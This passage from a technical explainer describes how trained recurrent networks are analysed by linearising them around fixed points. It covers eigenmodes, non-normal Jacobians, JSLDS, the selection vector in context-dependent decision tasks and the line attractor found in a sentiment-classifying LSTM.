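An input that arrived $k$ steps ago contributes $J^k J_{\text{inp}} x$. To simplify the power, write $J = R \Lambda L$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the columns of $R$ are the right eigenvectors $r_a$, and the rows of $L = R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell_a$. (This requires $N$ independent eigenvectors, which almost every matrix has.) Since $LR$ is the identity, $J^2 = R\Lambda L R \Lambda L = R\Lambda^2 L$, and in the same way $J^k = R\Lambda^k L$. Therefore

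$$J^k J_{\text{inp}}\, x = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\bigl(\ell_a \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\, x\bigr).$$

From right to left, the formula starts with $J_{\text{inp}} x$, the immediate change in the state caused by the input. The dot product of this vector with the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ is the amount of the change that enters mode $a$, so a change orthogonal to $\ell_a$ does not affect that mode. After $k$ steps, this amount has been scaled by $\lambda_a^k$ and lies along the right eigenvector $r_a$ in state space. It affects the output immediately only if the readout also responds to $r_a$.

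Because $LR$ is the identity, $\ell_a \cdot r_a = 1$, and $\ell_a \cdot r_b = 0$ for any two different modes $a$ and $b$. Doubling the length of $r_a$ therefore halves the length of $\ell_a$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fix the scale by giving $r_a$ unit length. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and the contribution of a pair rotates in a plane as it shrinks or grows.

### Time constants

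An eigenvalue such as 0.995 is hard to judge by eye, so researchers convert it into a number of steps. Setting the decay $|\lambda|^k$ equal to the exponential $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives $\ln|\lambda| = -1/\tau$, and so

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|.$$

After $\tau$ steps a decaying mode has shrunk to $1/e$, about 37% of its starting size.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Share left after 200 steps |
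|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | less than one part in a billion |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 82% |

When $\lambda$ is just below 1, $\tau$ is approximately $1/(1-\lambda)$, so each extra 9 in $\lambda$ (0.9, 0.99, 0.999) makes the memory about ten times longer. Because the formula takes an absolute value, $\tau$ doesn't show whether the mode decays or grows. An eigenvalue of 1.01 has a time constant of 100.5 steps, almost the same as 0.99, but its mode grows by a factor of $e$ in that time. An unstable mode can therefore look like a good memory in a plot that shows only time constants.

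### A two-unit example

Take a network with two units whose recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 0.5. Solving $Jr = r$ gives the right eigenvector $(1, 0)$ for the eigenvalue 1. This is the direction of the line attractor. Solving $\ell^\top J = \ell^\top$ for $\ell = (a, b)$ requires $0.5a + 0.5b = b$, so $a = b$ and the left eigenvector is $(1, 1)$. For the eigenvalue 0.5, the right eigenvector is $(1, -1)$ and the left one is $(0, -1)$. Adding up the two modes gives

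$$J^k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 - 0.5^k \\ 0 & 0.5^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an input pushes the state by $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the line. The state moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $(0.75, 0.25)$, then $(0.875, 0.125)$, and converges to $(1, 0)$. The network stores the whole input on the line, although the push had no component along it. A push of $(1, -1)$ does have a component along the line, but the state moves to $(0.5, -0.5)$, then $(0.25, -0.25)$, and converges back to the fixed point, so the network stores none of the input.

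In general, a push of $(a, b)$ ends at $(a + b, 0)$, and $a + b$ is its dot product with the left eigenvector. Judging the importance of inputs by how well they line up with the attractor would give the wrong answer for both pushes. The push of length 1 with the largest lasting effect is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which points 45 degrees away from the line and ends up 1.41 units along it.

None of this can happen if $J$ is *normal*, meaning that $JJ^\top = J^\top J$, as it is for all symmetric matrices. A real normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its left and right eigenvectors for a real eigenvalue point the same way, so the direction that selects an input is also the direction that stores it. In the example, $JJ^\top$ has a top-left entry of 1.25 and $J^\top J$ has 1, so $J$ is non-normal. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) measures non-normality by the angle between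 right eigenvectors, since smaller angles go with stronger temporary effects. The angle in the example is 45 degrees.

A non-normal system can amplify an input even when every mode decays. Suppose the matrix has 0.15 and 0.1 on the diagonal and 3 in the top-right corner. A displacement of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 0.1)$ after one step, about three times its original size, then $(0.75, 0.01)$ and $(0.14, 0.001)$. This growth can't be seen from the eigenvalues, 0.15 and 0.1, but it can be seen from the largest singular value, which is about 3 and is the greatest factor by which one step can stretch any displacement.

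Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, measured numbers much like these in a trained Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 units that attends to the same image repeatedly. At its fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, while the largest singular value had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. Much of this gap came from training, since the ratio between the two was about 7 with untrained recurrent weights and about 23 after training. Hannagan found that the amplification did not explain the waves of activity that cross the network, and left the purpose of the amplification open.

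Training does not make the product $DW$ symmetric, so the Jacobians are usually non-normal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the general eigendecomposition, which does not require perpendicular eigenvectors, throughout their comparison of architectures.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

Neuroscientists often write a vanilla RNN in terms of each unit's net input, before the nonlinearity, while machine-learning researchers use the unit's output. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, worked out how the two linearisations relate. The Jacobian is $DW$ for outputs, as above, and $WD$ for net inputs. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, and multiplying the eigenvectors of $WD$ by $D$ gives those of $DW$.

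The difference matters for inputs. Let $u$ be an external input to the units. For outputs, the immediate push is $Du$, which depends on the gains and so on the fixed point. For net inputs it is always $u$. The amount that enters a mode is the same either way, because the left eigenvector for net inputs is $D$ times the one for outputs:

$$\ell_{\text{out}} \cdot (Du) = (D\,\ell_{\text{out}}) \cdot u = \ell_{\text{net}} \cdot u.$$

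If a change of context changes the gains, the effect can appear as a rescaled input in an analysis of outputs, but it appears as a different left eigenvector in an analysis of net inputs. Pagan and colleagues note that Valerio Mante and colleagues used net inputs in their 2013 work on context-dependent decisions, and so did not study changes to the inputs themselves.

### Chaining linear systems

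A single linear system cannot have two attractors with a saddle between them, so approximating a whole network with this structure requires switching between linear systems as the state moves.

Sussillo and Barak tried this on their 100-unit moving-average network, which outputs the average of the last two input pulses and has the plane of 2,000 slow points. At each small time step, their procedure finds the slow point nearest to the current state, calculates the velocity from the linear equation at that point, and moves the state accordingly. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store the new value as "last" and shift the old "last" value to "second last". They used the real network for the one-second pulse, then ran the real network and the chain from the same state for 20 seconds.

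The mean squared error between the two was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the shifted one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that ranged from −1 to 1. The chain therefore reproduces the storage of the new value well but the shift only roughly. The real network's error on the task was around $10^{-7}$, so the chain explains how the network moves its memories but is a poor substitute for it. The test also provides little evidence about $J_{\text{inp}}$, because the real network processed every pulse.

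Linearisation errors also build up over time. In the sentiment LSTM, linearising at the nearest fixed point gives an error of about 10% over one step, but when the linear system runs for many steps, its path diverges from the LSTM's.

### Training the network and its linearisation together

Nothing in the standard method specifies which fixed point to use for a given state. The nearest one is a reasonable guess, but it may lie on the wrong side of a boundary. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, by Jimmy Smith, Scott Linderman and David Sussillo, replaces the guess with a learned function. A switching linear dynamical system is a model with several sets of linear equations and a rule for choosing between them. In the Jacobian version (JSLDS), the equations come from the Jacobians of a recurrent network, and training fits three components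 at once:

- an ordinary recurrent network $F$, with state $h_t$;
- an *expansion network* $E$, a small two-layer network that takes a state and outputs a point $e_t$ to linearise around;
- the switching linear system, which has its own state $a_t$ and no weights beyond those of $F$ and $E$.

The linear system follows

$$a_t = e_t + J_{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*), \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

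This is the equation for a true fixed point, with no constant for leftover motion, so it is accurate only if $e_t$ barely moves under $F$. The training loss enforces that:

$$\lambda_{\text{RNN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}} + \lambda_e \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t, x^*)\rVert^2 + \lambda_a \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t \rVert^2.$$

The symbols $\lambda$ are weights, not eigenvalues. The first two terms penalise the task errors of the recurrent network and the linear system. The third pushes each $e_t$ towards a fixed or slow point, and the fourth keeps the trajectories of the two systems close together. Smith and colleagues gave the third term a weight of 100, against 1 to 3 for the task terms, because the linearisation is of little use unless the points are nearly fixed.

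After training, $E$ supplies a point for every state, so no separate search for fixed points is needed. $E$ can also vary that point continuously, which suits a line attractor better than a fixed list of points does.

Smith and colleagues compared JSLDS with the standard method on two synthetic tasks, each 25 steps long, with ten random initialisations per method. They measured error as the distance between the true and approximate states, divided by the size of the true state.

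| Task | Network | Standard method | JSLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the last nonzero pulse on each of three channels | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Add up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a cue | vanilla RNN, 128 units | 0.385 | 0.009 |

The standard method had an easier test than JSLDS. It predicted only one step ahead from the true state each time, because longer runs diverged, while JSLDS ran through the whole sequence without being reset to the true state.

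But the two columns describe different networks, since co-training also changes the network under study. On the memory task, a GRU trained in the ordinary way had stable fixed points for its eight memories and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU had eight marginally stable points instead, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of an ordinary GRU, it moved to the new solution as well. Part of the lower error therefore comes from a network that is easier to linearise. JSLDS can't be used to explain an existing network on this task, because it replaces the mechanism. (The task may also be lenient. Each channel receives a new pulse on two steps out of three, so memories rarely have to last long.)

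The result for adding up signals is better evidence for the method. Smith and colleagues found essentially the same solution there with and without co-training, in which one mode has an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decay quickly. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the approximation itself.

They also put JSLDS inside LFADS, a model that infers firing rates from recorded spikes, and trained it on 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. Although the expansion points varied slightly, the linear system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial. An LFADS model without co-training also learned a single linear system. Four of the co-trained system's rotation frequencies closely matched those from jPCA, an established method for finding rotations in neural data.

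Smith and colleagues suggest using JSLDS to look for the limits of fixed-point analysis, since they expect JSLDS to fail only when switching between linearisations can't describe the dynamics. None of their three tasks produced such a failure. If JSLDS did fail, the cause would be unclear at first, because the expansion network might have trained badly.

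## What the method found in networks trained on small tasks

Sussillo and Barak applied their search to three trained networks in 2013, and a study of monkeys applied it to a fourth later that year. All four networks started with random weights, and training specified only the correct outputs, so any fixed points were learned rather than built in by a designer. The evidence that a network uses its fixed points is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

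### A three-bit memory

The first task has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output has to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. Engineers call a device that does this for one input a flip-flop. The network must be able to store any of $2^3 = 8$ combinations of signs.

Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 units with random recurrent weights. Their training method, FORCE, changed only the readout weights. This still changed the dynamics because the outputs feed back into the network, so changing three readouts has the same effect as adding a matrix of rank 3 to the recurrent weights.

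The search started from 600 states on paths that covered every switch between memories, and it found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions each.

The attractors explain how the network holds a memory. The saddles are involved in switching, and a single unit is enough to show how. Take the update

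$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Without input, the unit has attractors near 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable fixed point at 0, where small displacements double at every step. If the unit is at −0.96, a pulse of 1.90 moves it to about −0.015, and it then returns to −0.96. A pulse of 1.93 moves it to about 0.015, and it continues to 0.96. A pulse close to the threshold therefore leaves the state close to the unstable point for several steps. A saddle in the large network works the same way along its one unstable direction.

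Sussillo and Barak ran the same experiment on the large network, for the switch from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As they increased the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. They also started the network just off each saddle, along the saddle's unstable direction, and the network's paths led to the attractors on either side. This is good evidence that the saddle controls the switch. They tested only one of the 24 single-bit switches this closely, though the others look similar in their plot.

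The eight memories lie roughly at the corners of a cube, which has 12 edges, so 12 saddles would be enough to provide one for each single-bit switch. The network has 16, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with Hopfield-type networks designed to store eight patterns, which have no redundant saddles. The two points with four unstable directions also seem redundant. Paths from them lead to three different memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for these points.

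### A sine-wave generator

In the second task, a network of 200 units receives a constant number and must produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on that number. The 51 frequencies were equally spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, giving periods of about 63 to 10 units. During training, Sussillo and Barak briefly drove the network with the correct sine wave to set its starting state, but after training it needed only the constant input. The training method, Hessian-free optimisation, changed all the weights this time.

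The network's state moves around a closed loop for as long as the input lasts. Sussillo and Barak ran the search once per frequency, with that frequency's input switched on, and found a fixed point in the middle of every loop. For the four slowest waves they also found a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside because the central point matched the pattern in the other 47 cases.

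Each central point has 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues form a complex pair $a \pm ib$. Near the point, a displacement in the unstable plane grows like $e^{at}$ while it rotates by $b$ radians per unit of time. The imaginary part $b$ therefore predicts the frequency, and it matched the target frequency very closely in all 51 cases.

This works partly because the linear term still outweighs the quadratic one on the loop. But a linear system with positive $a$ spirals outwards forever, so it can't predict the loop's size. The growth stops because the tanh units saturate.

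Sussillo and Barak did not perturb this network as they did the flip-flop network, so the evidence that its fixed points matter is the match in frequency. The same simple rule correctly predicts 51 frequencies without being fitted to them, which would be hard to explain if the fixed points were irrelevant.

### A moving average

The third network has 100 units and receives pulses with random values between −1 and 1, each lasting one second, with 5 to 30 seconds between them. After each pulse it has to output the average of the last two. A second input signals when a pulse is present, since a pulse with a value near 0 would otherwise look like no pulse.

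For this task, the network has to store the values of the last two pulses, not just their average. If the pulses were 0.6 and then 0.2, the average is 0.4, and a new pulse of −0.4 should change it to −0.1. If they came in the opposite order, the average is also 0.4, but the same new pulse should change it to 0.1.

A designer would probably build a plane of attracting fixed points, with one dimension for each number. Training produced something close to that. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, and at each point two eigenvalues were close to zero (in continuous time) while the other 98 modes decayed quickly. Only two points on the sheet were slow enough to count as true fixed points. One attracted states along both directions of the sheet, and the other attracted them along one direction and repelled them along the second.

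These two points determine where a memory would drift if the network ran for a very long time. Sussillo and Barak ran it for 1,000 seconds from many places on the sheet and saw an orderly flow around the two points. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, which is too short for the drift to matter. They argue that a network doesn't need to learn exact fixed points when the task doesn't require infinite memory.

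Their test of this structure was the chain of linear systems described in the previous section, which reproduced the storage of new values better than the shifting of old ones. (They also added random noise to the weights of this network, an experiment that bears on how exact an attractor has to be.)

### Choosing which signal to add up

The fourth network modelled a decision that monkeys had learned to make. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques a cloud of moving coloured dots for three quarters of a second. On some trials the monkey had to report whether the dots moved mostly left or mostly right, and on others whether they were mostly red or mostly green, by looking at one of two targets. A cue at the point where the monkey fixed its gaze showed which question applied. Motion and colour signals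 were both present on every trial, so the monkey had to use one and ignore the other. Both signals were noisy, so it helped to add up evidence over time.

They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals (the pooled activity of a few neighbouring neurons) in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, so the "population state" in their analysis combines recordings from many days. They used regression to find the directions in state space that reflected the choice, the motion signal, the colour signal and the context.

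As the dots played, the state moved gradually along the choice direction, while motion and colour pushed it sideways along their own directions. The recordings from monkey A are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state further than medium-strength relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. The directions for choice, motion and colour also stayed about the same in both contexts. In monkey F, the results for motion agreed, but the colour signal looked much like a choice signal, and Mante and colleagues could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal.

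They then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. It received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0, which indicated which signal was relevant. At the end of each trial, its output had to be +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the relevant signal. The context inputs did not weaken either signal on its way in, so the network had to select the relevant one internally.

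The search found an approximate line attractor along the choice direction when the context input was on and the sensory inputs were zero. At each end of the line was an attractor, one for each possible answer. Each context had its own line in a different part of state space, and only one line existed at a time. Position along the line stores the evidence so far. The line attractor explains how the network adds up a signal but not how it ignores one, because both motion and colour pulses pushed the state partly along the line in both contexts.

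### The selection vector

The rest of the mechanism depends on each mode's left eigenvector, which determines how much of an input the mode keeps. Mante and colleagues call the left eigenvector of the line attractor's mode the *selection vector*.

A made-up system with three state variables shows how it works. The first variable is position along the line. A motion pulse pushes the state by $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and a colour pulse pushes it by $(0.5, 0, 1)$, so both move it the same distance along the line. In the motion context, let the recurrent Jacobian be

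$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After a motion pulse, the position along the line goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and converges to 1. After a colour pulse, it goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and converges to 0. The network integrates the motion pulse, while the effect of the colour pulse decays to zero, although both enter at full strength. The selection vector here is $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$, and its dot product is 1 with the motion pulse and 0 with the colour pulse.

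In the colour context, the values 0.25 and −0.25 in the top row swap. The selection vector becomes $(1, -0.5, 0.5)$, and the network keeps the colour pulse and loses the motion pulse. The line attractor, the right eigenvector $(1, 0, 0)$, has the same direction in both contexts. The selection vector can change without the line attractor changing direction only because the Jacobian is non-normal.

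In the trained network, the context input moves the state to a region where the units have different gains, which changes the Jacobian. This change rotates the selection vector but hardly rotates the line attractor.

Mante and colleagues tested this with one-millisecond pulses applied at the fixed points. Immediately after a motion pulse, the network's state had moved similarly along the line in the two contexts. During the relaxation afterwards, this movement grew in the motion context and reversed in the colour context, and the linear approximation closely matched the full network. At every fixed point along both lines, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

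Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, studied a similar network without linearising around fixed points. They measured how much a small change in each input changes the network's state over the trial. At first the state was about equally sensitive to both inputs, but by the time of the answer its sensitivity to the irrelevant input had nearly vanished. The effect of the relevant input also became more aligned with the main recurrent direction of the weights, while the effect of the irrelevant input became less aligned. These results fit the selection-vector account and don't depend on the linear approximation being accurate.

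### Whether brains do the same

The network reproduced the main features of the monkeys' population activity, and many neuroscientists took selection by a turning vector as the leading explanation of the behaviour. One mismatch was clear from the start, as the sideways push from motion and colour faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared but lasted in the network as long as the input did. Mante and colleagues suggested that the push fades in monkeys because sensory input to the prefrontal cortex weakens once the animal has decided.

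The bigger problem is that other mechanisms produce much the same activity. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out what the alternatives are. Let $s$ be the selection vector and $i$ the push from an input pulse, so that the lasting movement along the line is $s \cdot i$. To solve the task, a network needs this to be larger when the input is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

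$$s_{\text{rel}} \cdot i_{\text{rel}} - s_{\text{irr}} \cdot i_{\text{irr}} = \Delta s \cdot \bar{i} + \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i.$$

A bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ means the difference between them. The context can change the selection vector, or it can change the input. A change in the input can in turn be along the line attractor (direct) or at right angles to it (indirect). In the made-up system, each of these solves the task for the motion pulse:

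| What the context changes | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | Motion push, relevant / irrelevant | Movement at once | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 0.5, −0.5) / (1, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0) in both | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| Input, indirectly | (1, 0.5, 0.5) in both | (0.5, 1, 0) / (0.5, −1, 0) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| Input, directly | (1, 0.5, 0.5) in both | (0.5, 1, 0) / (−0.5, 1, 0) | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / 0 |

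The three solutions bring the network to the same final state, but only a direct change of the input separates the contexts immediately. With the other two, the contexts separate as the state relaxes back to the line attractor.

Pagan and colleagues built networks with every mixture of these solutions, and all of them produced population activity that looked like the monkeys'. So the resemblance between the monkeys and the trained network of 2013 does not show that the monkeys use the selection vector rather than another solution. The original analysis could not have detected the alternatives in that network, because it linearised in terms of net inputs.

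To look for differences between individuals, researchers trained rats to judge sounds. Each trial had a 1.3-second train of short tones, about 40 per second, each from the left or right and either high or low. In some blocks of trials the rat had to report which side had played more tones, and in others whether more had been high or low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats.

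Because the tones came at random but known times, Pagan and colleagues could estimate how a single tone moved the neural state along the choice direction, and how quickly the responses in the two contexts diverged afterwards. All the rats performed the task well, but the speed of this divergence varied widely between rats and, even within one rat, between the side of the tones and their pitch. Networks trained in the ordinary way mostly rely on changing the selection vector, which covers only part of this range of speeds.

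The theory also predicts that if the contexts diverge slowly, context should affect behaviour less for late tones than for early ones, because a tone just before the decision has no time to be selected or rejected, whereas if they diverge at once, context should matter equally throughout. The correlation between the neural and behavioural measures was −0.73, negative as predicted. There are only 14 data points (two per rat), but the two measures used tones from different halves of the trial, so shared noise is an unlikely explanation. This is some of the best evidence that animals use something like a line attractor for this kind of decision, since the prediction comes from the way states relax back to the line.

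The rat data measure only speed, so they can't distinguish a change of selection vector from an indirect change of input, both of which are slow. The monkey data have the same ambiguity. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical systems to the 2013 recordings. One version let context change the recurrent dynamics but not the inputs, and another did the reverse. Both predicted held-out conditions about equally well, and a version in which neither could change did substantially worse. The better models also needed three dimensions each for motion and colour, whereas the 2013 network received a single number for each.

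Researchers have since looked for other ways to separate the mechanisms, such as the rank of the recurrent weights. Pagan and colleagues point out that a network with rank-1 weights can only change its inputs, because changing the selection vector requires a rank of at least 2. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* extends this idea by connecting selection-vector changes to the dimensionality of a network's activity. A reviewer cautioned, and the researchers acknowledge, that the connection may not hold in real recordings, where much of the activity encodes things unrelated to the task.

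It is also unclear how much of the selection happens in the prefrontal cortex. *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* reports attractor dynamics that change with the task in the higher visual cortex of macaques, an earlier stage of the pathway. A line attractor can describe only part of the decision. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that prefrontal activity accumulates evidence along a straight line and then begins to rotate. Pagan and colleagues saw a similar turn in their rats and restricted their analysis to the straight part, when evidence was still arriving.

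## The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

The four networks in the last section learned small tasks that researchers designed, so their fixed points may reflect those tasks more than anything general about recurrent networks. Online reviews are much messier, with a large vocabulary, digressions and mixed opinions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to label such reviews as positive or negative, and found that the networks add up the sentiment of the words along a line of slow points, much as the 2013 decision network added up motion or colour. Their main case is an LSTM trained on reviews from Yelp, where customers rate restaurants and other businesses.

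### The classifier

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the dataset from about 1.6 million Yelp reviews. They labelled one-star and two-star reviews negative and higher-rated ones positive. Half of the reviews in the final dataset are positive, so random guessing scores 50%.

The LSTM reads a review one token (roughly a word) at a time, and its readout after the last token gives the predicted label. Training provides only the correct label for each whole review, without marking which words are positive or requiring the network to keep a running score. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the best LSTM they trained, which labelled 95.05% of the test reviews correctly.

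It is a small classifier from 2019, and they studied it as a test case, not as a strong language model. Large language models now do better on similar data. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, report 98.0% on Amazon reviews, against 88.2% for a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. (On a sentiment task that the language models were less likely to have seen in training, the simple classifier won by 81.7% to 73.0%.)

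Plots of the LSTM's individual units over a review are hard to interpret. Some units in recurrent networks follow something recognisable, but most don't. The hidden state as a whole is much simpler. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran principal components analysis on the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews, and two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions.

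In a plot of the top two components, the states form a long, thin cloud. The state starts near the middle and moves towards one end during a positive review and towards the other during a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" move it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely move it. A line attractor could produce this cloud, but so could other mechanisms, such as forgetting everything except the last few sentiment words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore drew four predictions from the line-attractor hypothesis and tested each one.

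### The fixed points form a line

The fixed points should lie along a curve that runs in roughly the same direction as the readout weights. If the curve ran at right angles to the readout weights, the state could move along it without changing the output.

The search used zero input and started from states that the LSTM visits on reviews. It found about 500 slow points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. Here $q$ is the squared change averaged over the units, so a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per token at these points. Even if it always drifted in the same direction, it would move by less than 0.02 during an average review of about 175 words. Other tolerances gave similar results.

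Maheswaranathan and colleagues projected the slow points onto the principal components of the hidden states. This projection kept nearly all the variance among the slow points, although the researchers had fitted the components only to the hidden states. The points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights.

A flat sheet seen edge-on also looks like a line, so they checked the shape in the full state space with locally linear embedding. This method assigns coordinates to each point based on its position relative to its neighbours. A single coordinate, running from −1 to 1, agreed well with the position along the curve in the plot. This supports a line but doesn't settle the question, because the method returns one coordinate whenever a user requests one. The eigenvalues are better evidence against a sheet, because a sheet would have two very slow modes at every point.

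### Positions on the line persist

Without input, a state near the line should quickly return to it and then stop moving. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the LSTM from randomly chosen states it had visited on test reviews and ran it with zero input. In every run, its speed relative to the size of the state fell close to zero within a few steps, and was often low from the start. The LSTM therefore spends most of a review close to a fixed point.

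They then computed the recurrent Jacobian at each point. Nearly all the eigenmodes are stable, and only a few have eigenvalues close to 1. The approximate time constants show how much of a push from the first word survives to the end of an average review:

| Mode | Time constant (tokens) | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 1,000 | 84% |
| Next two | 100 | 17% |

The remaining modes decay even faster. So the slowest mode can carry evidence from the first sentence to the last, while the next two mostly reflect the later part of the review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect that several modes contribute to the network's performance, but they analyzed only the slowest in the rest of their work.

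An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work in 2019 and posted its reviews, pointed out that the time constants and the error of the linear approximation vary along the line, and that the residual speed probably does too. The reviewer suggested testing whether evidence builds up faster where the drift is larger. This would have been a good test because it ties a measured property of the fixed points to the network's behaviour on the real reviews it classifies, but the published analysis doesn't include it.

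### Words push in opposite directions

Near each fixed point, positive and negative words should move the state in opposite directions, and neutral words should hardly move it. To choose the words, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights regardless of word order. They took 100 words with clearly positive weights, 100 with clearly negative weights and 100 with weights near zero.

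For each word vector $x$, they computed the immediate change in the hidden state, $J_{\text{inp}}\,x$, at many points on the line. Positive and negative words formed two groups on opposite sides of the fixed point, with neutral words close to it.

Parts of the immediate push fade within a few tokens. The lasting part is the amount that enters the slowest mode, $\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x$, where $\ell_1$ is the left eigenvector of that mode (the selection vector from the last section). Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this amount the *input projection*. On average, it was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words.

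The same pattern held all along the line, as it must if the LSTM keeps an accurate count. If "great" moved the state by 1 in the middle of the line but by only 0.1 near the positive end, its effect would depend on what came before it, and a long run of praise would move the state little farther than a short one.

This test covers words that another classifier, trained for the same task, scored as having strong or negligible sentiment. It doesn't measure how well the LSTM and the bag-of-words classifier agree on the thousands of words in between.

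### Pushes end up along the line

The slowest mode stores an input along its right eigenvector $r_1$, so at each fixed point $r_1$ should point along the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the overlap between $r_1$ and the line's main direction at all the fixed points and found that it was high, far above the overlap for random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, since two of them are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the plots also show $r_1$ running along the line.

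Part of this result follows from the existence of the line. Let $h(\theta)$ be a smooth curve of exact fixed points, with $\theta$ the position along it. Then $F(h(\theta), 0) = h(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$J_{\text{rec}}\,h'(\theta) = h'(\theta).$$

The tangent to the curve, $h'(\theta)$, is therefore always a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For slow points, this holds only approximately, with an error that depends on how quickly the leftover velocity changes from one point to the next. The measured alignment is so mainly a check that the 500 points form a continuous line and not a set of unrelated slow points.

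The strongest evidence that the LSTM uses its line attractor is that the left eigenvector separates positive from negative words and that the line aligns with the readout weights. Neither result follows from the existence of the line, since a network could have a line attractor whose left eigenvector was unrelated to sentiment, or one where position along the line had no effect on the readout.

### A short review, word by word

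The following example uses invented numbers, not measurements from the LSTM. The review is "The soup was awesome, the service was bad, the coffee was good." Let "awesome" have a lasting push of +2, "bad" −1, "good" +1 and all the other words 0. This scale comes from *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, which uses it for an artificial language. The state has two coordinates:

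- *Position along the line*, which belongs to the slowest mode. At each token it is multiplied by 0.999.
- *Distance off the line*, which belongs to a fast mode. At each token it is multiplied by 0.5.

To keep things simple, each sentiment word pushes both coordinates by the same amount, and the readout responds only to the position.

| Words read | Push | Position along the line | Distance off the line |
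|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| awesome | +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| the service was | 0 | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| bad | −1 | 0.99 | −0.88 |
| the coffee was | 0 | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| good | +1 | 1.99 | 0.95 |

The state starts at the neutral point of the line. "Awesome" moves it forwards along the line and also sideways, off the line. During the next three neutral words, the sideways part shrinks to an eighth of its size, while the position along the line hardly changes. "Bad" then halves that position, and "good" restores it. The final position and the label are both positive.

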